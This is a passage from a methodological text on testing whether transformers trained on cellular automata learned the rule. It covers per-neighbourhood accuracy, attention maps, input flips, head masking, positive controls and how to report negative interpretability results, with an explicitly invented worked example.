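A model may also fail because a test requires more than knowing the rule. Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, trained four-layer models with eight heads per layer on rows of 20 cells, using rules with five-cell neighbourhoods. Given ten rows generated by a rule it had not been trained on, a model predicted 96% of cells correctly in the next row. Models trained to predict further ahead got 80% right two rows ahead and less than 75% beyond that. Burtsev judged learning by accuracy and did not show attention maps.

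Part of the difficulty was applying the rule repeatedly rather than inferring it. Models given the rule as input predicted the first two rows nearly perfectly, but their accuracy still fell to about 75% after that. Models needed more layers to predict further ahead, about two for one step, four for two steps, seven for three and ten for four.

The expected attention pattern also changes with the number of steps predicted. A cell one step ahead depends on 5 cells, and each further step adds 4, so a cell four steps ahead depends on 17. If a head gathered everything needed for four steps at once, it would spread its weight over 17 of the 20 cells and look almost uniform. If the model applied the rule layer by layer, each step could show a five-cell window. Both patterns are compatible with the model having learned the rule.

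Guo and Liu retrained Burtsev's architecture on their two-dimensional automata. Two of the three copies predicted about 98% of cells correctly one step ahead, but all three completed only about 4% of eight-step sequences. Models that ignored the observed frames also completed about 4%, although they got only two thirds of cells right. The share of whole sequences completed is a good test of exact learning, but here it could not distinguish partial learning from none.

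### A worked case

This invented example shows how different tests fit together. A transformer with four layers of eight heads reads a ring of 20 cells, with one token per cell and no mask, and predicts the next row under Rule 150. A researcher expects each cell to attend to itself and its two neighbours. Averaged over all heads, positions and inputs, those three cells receive 17% of the attention, compared with 15% (3/20) if attention were uniform.

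#### Accuracy on all eight neighbourhoods

The researcher should first measure accuracy separately for each of the eight neighbourhoods. The ring has only $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ states, so the researcher can test all of them. A model with one wrong entry in its rule table would still get 87.5% of cells right. A model that ignored one of the three cells would get 50%, because under XOR the answer is independent of the other two.

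Errors may also cluster at certain positions. One of Guo and Liu's Game of Life models completed only 39% of sequences, but 95% of its errors were in the 28 border cells of the 64-cell grid. Its position encoding could not represent how neighbourhoods wrap around the edges, so the model may have learned the rule well everywhere else.

#### Maps for each head and position

Suppose the model gets every state right. The 17% is an average over 32 heads, and a single strong head could account for all of the excess:

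$$\frac{0.79 + 31 \times 0.15}{32} = 0.17$$

Here, 31 heads are uniform and one puts 79% of its weight on the neighbourhood, which gives an average of 17%. The average would be the same if 2.4% of all attention rows were perfectly focused on the neighbourhood and the rest were uniform. Separate maps would reveal either case. The researcher should also check the two side cells alone, for which chance is 10%, because the residual stream already supplies the centre cell.

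Even if no head stands out, a preference this weak could be enough. Suppose one head gives each cell in the neighbourhood a weight of 0.0567 and each of the other 17 cells 0.0488. If $T$ cells in the ring are alive, including $N$ in the neighbourhood, and the head copies their states, it outputs

$$0.0488\,T + 0.0078\,N$$

A second head with uniform attention outputs $0.05\,T$. A sufficiently precise MLP can use this to cancel the first term and recover $N$, which is all that Rule 150 requires.

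#### Flipping each input cell

The input-flip test changes one cell at a time and records how often the prediction changes. For a cell at distance $d$ from the one being predicted, the score is

$$F_d = P\big(\hat{y}_i(x) \ne \hat{y}_i(x^{(i+d)})\big)$$

where $x^{(i+d)}$ is the input with cell $i+d$ flipped. Under Rule 150, the score should be 1 for the three cells in the neighbourhood and 0 for the other 17. Other rules predict different scores. Under Rule 110, the left cell affects the answer only when the other two are both alive, so its score should be 0.25, while the centre and right cells should each score 0.75.

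If a model gets every state right, its flip scores follow from the rule and add nothing. The test is more useful for a model that makes errors. For example, if a model has 50% accuracy and a score of 0 for the left cell, its predictions don't depend on that cell. The scores show which cells affect the prediction, but not how information from those cells reaches it.

#### Masking the neighbours

To test whether the model relies on attention to the neighbourhood, the researcher masks the neighbourhood and compares the errors with those from masking three random cells, as in the experiments by Kazemian and colleagues. Here the random cells hold about 15% of the attention weight and the neighbourhood holds 17%, so the two masks remove similar amounts. The test should cover both single heads and whole layers, in case the model uses several heads to read the neighbourhood.

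A mask can block too much. If no other position can read a cell in any layer, predictions at other positions cannot depend on it. Every algorithm would then fail on Rule 150, so the failure would confirm only that the masking code works.

Such a check is still worthwhile. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found a mistake in existing code for removing a head. The code zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads together. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects of this faulty removal correlated at only 0.057 with those of the correct method, and the two methods' five most important heads did not overlap.

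Huang also recommends measuring the log-probability of the correct answer. GPT-2 scored 99.5% on the copying task and 0% on an arithmetic task. Accuracy can't fall below 0%, and near 100% it can stay the same even when the model becomes much less confident in its answers.

#### Forcing uniform attention

Finally, the researcher sets every attention weight to 0.05 without retraining. If accuracy doesn't fall, the slightly larger weights on the neighbourhood don't matter, and the value vectors and MLPs are separating the cells. If accuracy falls, the differences in attention may matter, or the change may have produced vectors that later layers can't process correctly. A one-layer model without a mask couldn't compute this rule with uniform attention, but this model has four layers.

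| Results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Every state correct; one head focuses on the neighbourhood; masking it there causes errors | The model learned the rule, and averaging hid the pattern |
| Every state correct; only masking many heads together causes more errors than the control | The model learned the rule, and several heads share the work |
| Every state correct, even with uniform attention | The model learned the rule and doesn't need selective attention |
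| Every state correct; uniform attention causes errors, but masking the neighbourhood does no more harm than the control | The model learned the rule, probably using a pattern or route that the researcher did not predict |
| 87.5% correct, with all errors in one neighbourhood | The model learned seven of the eight entries |
| About 50% correct; flipping the neighbours matters no more than flipping other cells | The model did not learn the rule |
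| Correct on a few familiar sequences, with no other inputs tested | Undecided |

In each of these cases, accuracy shows whether the model learned the rule, and the attention tests help explain how. A model with a perfect score on all 1,048,576 states has learned the rule, whatever the attention tests show.

### Positive controls

A search that finds no pattern is informative only if it would have found the pattern had it been there. A positive control checks this by running the same search on a model that is known to contain the pattern.

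One way to get such a model is to build it by hand. Gray proves that a single transformer layer can compute any three-cell rule with one head for the left neighbour, one for the right and an MLP with eight hidden units. Another way is to add a bonus $c$ to the scores of the correct positions, as Baherwani and colleagues did during training. In the worked case, if all other scores are equal, the neighbourhood then receives

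$$\frac{3e^c}{3e^c + 17}$$

of the attention. This is 17% for $c = 0.15$, 32% for $c = 1$, 57% for $c = 2$ and 91% for $c = 4$. The researcher can add the bonus to one of the 32 heads and increase it until the search finds the pattern. If this happens only at $c = 2$, a negative result says little about patterns with less than 57% of the weight.

A planted pattern may be easier to find than one that develops in training, so a trained model is a useful second control. The automaton models of Kazemian and colleagues would suit a search for neighbourhood patterns, since masking has already shown that those models use the cells they attend to.

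A positive control can fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether removing a feature's direction from a language model's vectors harms prediction of the word linked to that feature. Its positive control removes the direction with the strongest immediate influence on the word's score. The test detected this removal in 79% and 100% of cases at two layers of Pythia-160M, but in only 55% and 7% at two layers of Pythia-410M. At the layer with the 7% rate, the removal harmed prediction of the linked word less than prediction of other text in 93% of cases, so the control did not have its intended effect. The study therefore relied on the control only in Pythia-160M.

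The search also needs a control that should not produce the pattern. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports that attention maps kept their linguistic structure under perturbations, so a search for such structure alone could give a positive result when it should not.

### Reporting a negative result

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends concluding "not established" when a test of a model's internal workings finds no effect. The result applies only to the intervention, location, measure and strength tested, because the model might use another mechanism. For a missing attention pattern, a report should therefore give the heads and positions searched, the inputs, the threshold for counting a pattern as present and the number of seeds.

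The number of seeds limits how general the conclusion can be. If none of three models shows a pattern, up to 63% of models trained the same way could still have it, at 95% confidence. If none of ten does, the limit is 26%. Results can vary widely between seeds. Three copies of Guo and Liu's eight-layer transformer completed 4%, 85% and 69% of sequences on new rules. Training time matters too. In Gray's experiment, four of the neighbourhoods had no successes after 50 passes but ten out of ten after 220.

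For the invented model, a good negative report might read as follows:

The search covered all 32 heads at every position, on all 1,048,576 states, in ten trained copies. No head put more than 30% of its weight on the three-cell neighbourhood. The same search found a planted pattern with 32% of the weight in every copy. All ten copies predicted every cell correctly, so they have learned the rule, although the search did not establish the expected pattern in them.

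An experiment can also show that heads affect a task without showing that they specialise in it, as Huang's did for copying. Huang chose five heads using half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. But the evidence that the heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker still in a larger repeat (p = 0.274).

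Some negative results are evidence against a claim rather than just a lack of support for it. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* tested a group of heads in the language model OLMoE. The heads seemed to work together on certain inputs, but removing them improved the model's predictions on those inputs. A weak test might have missed harm from removing the heads, but it would be much less likely to find a clear improvement.
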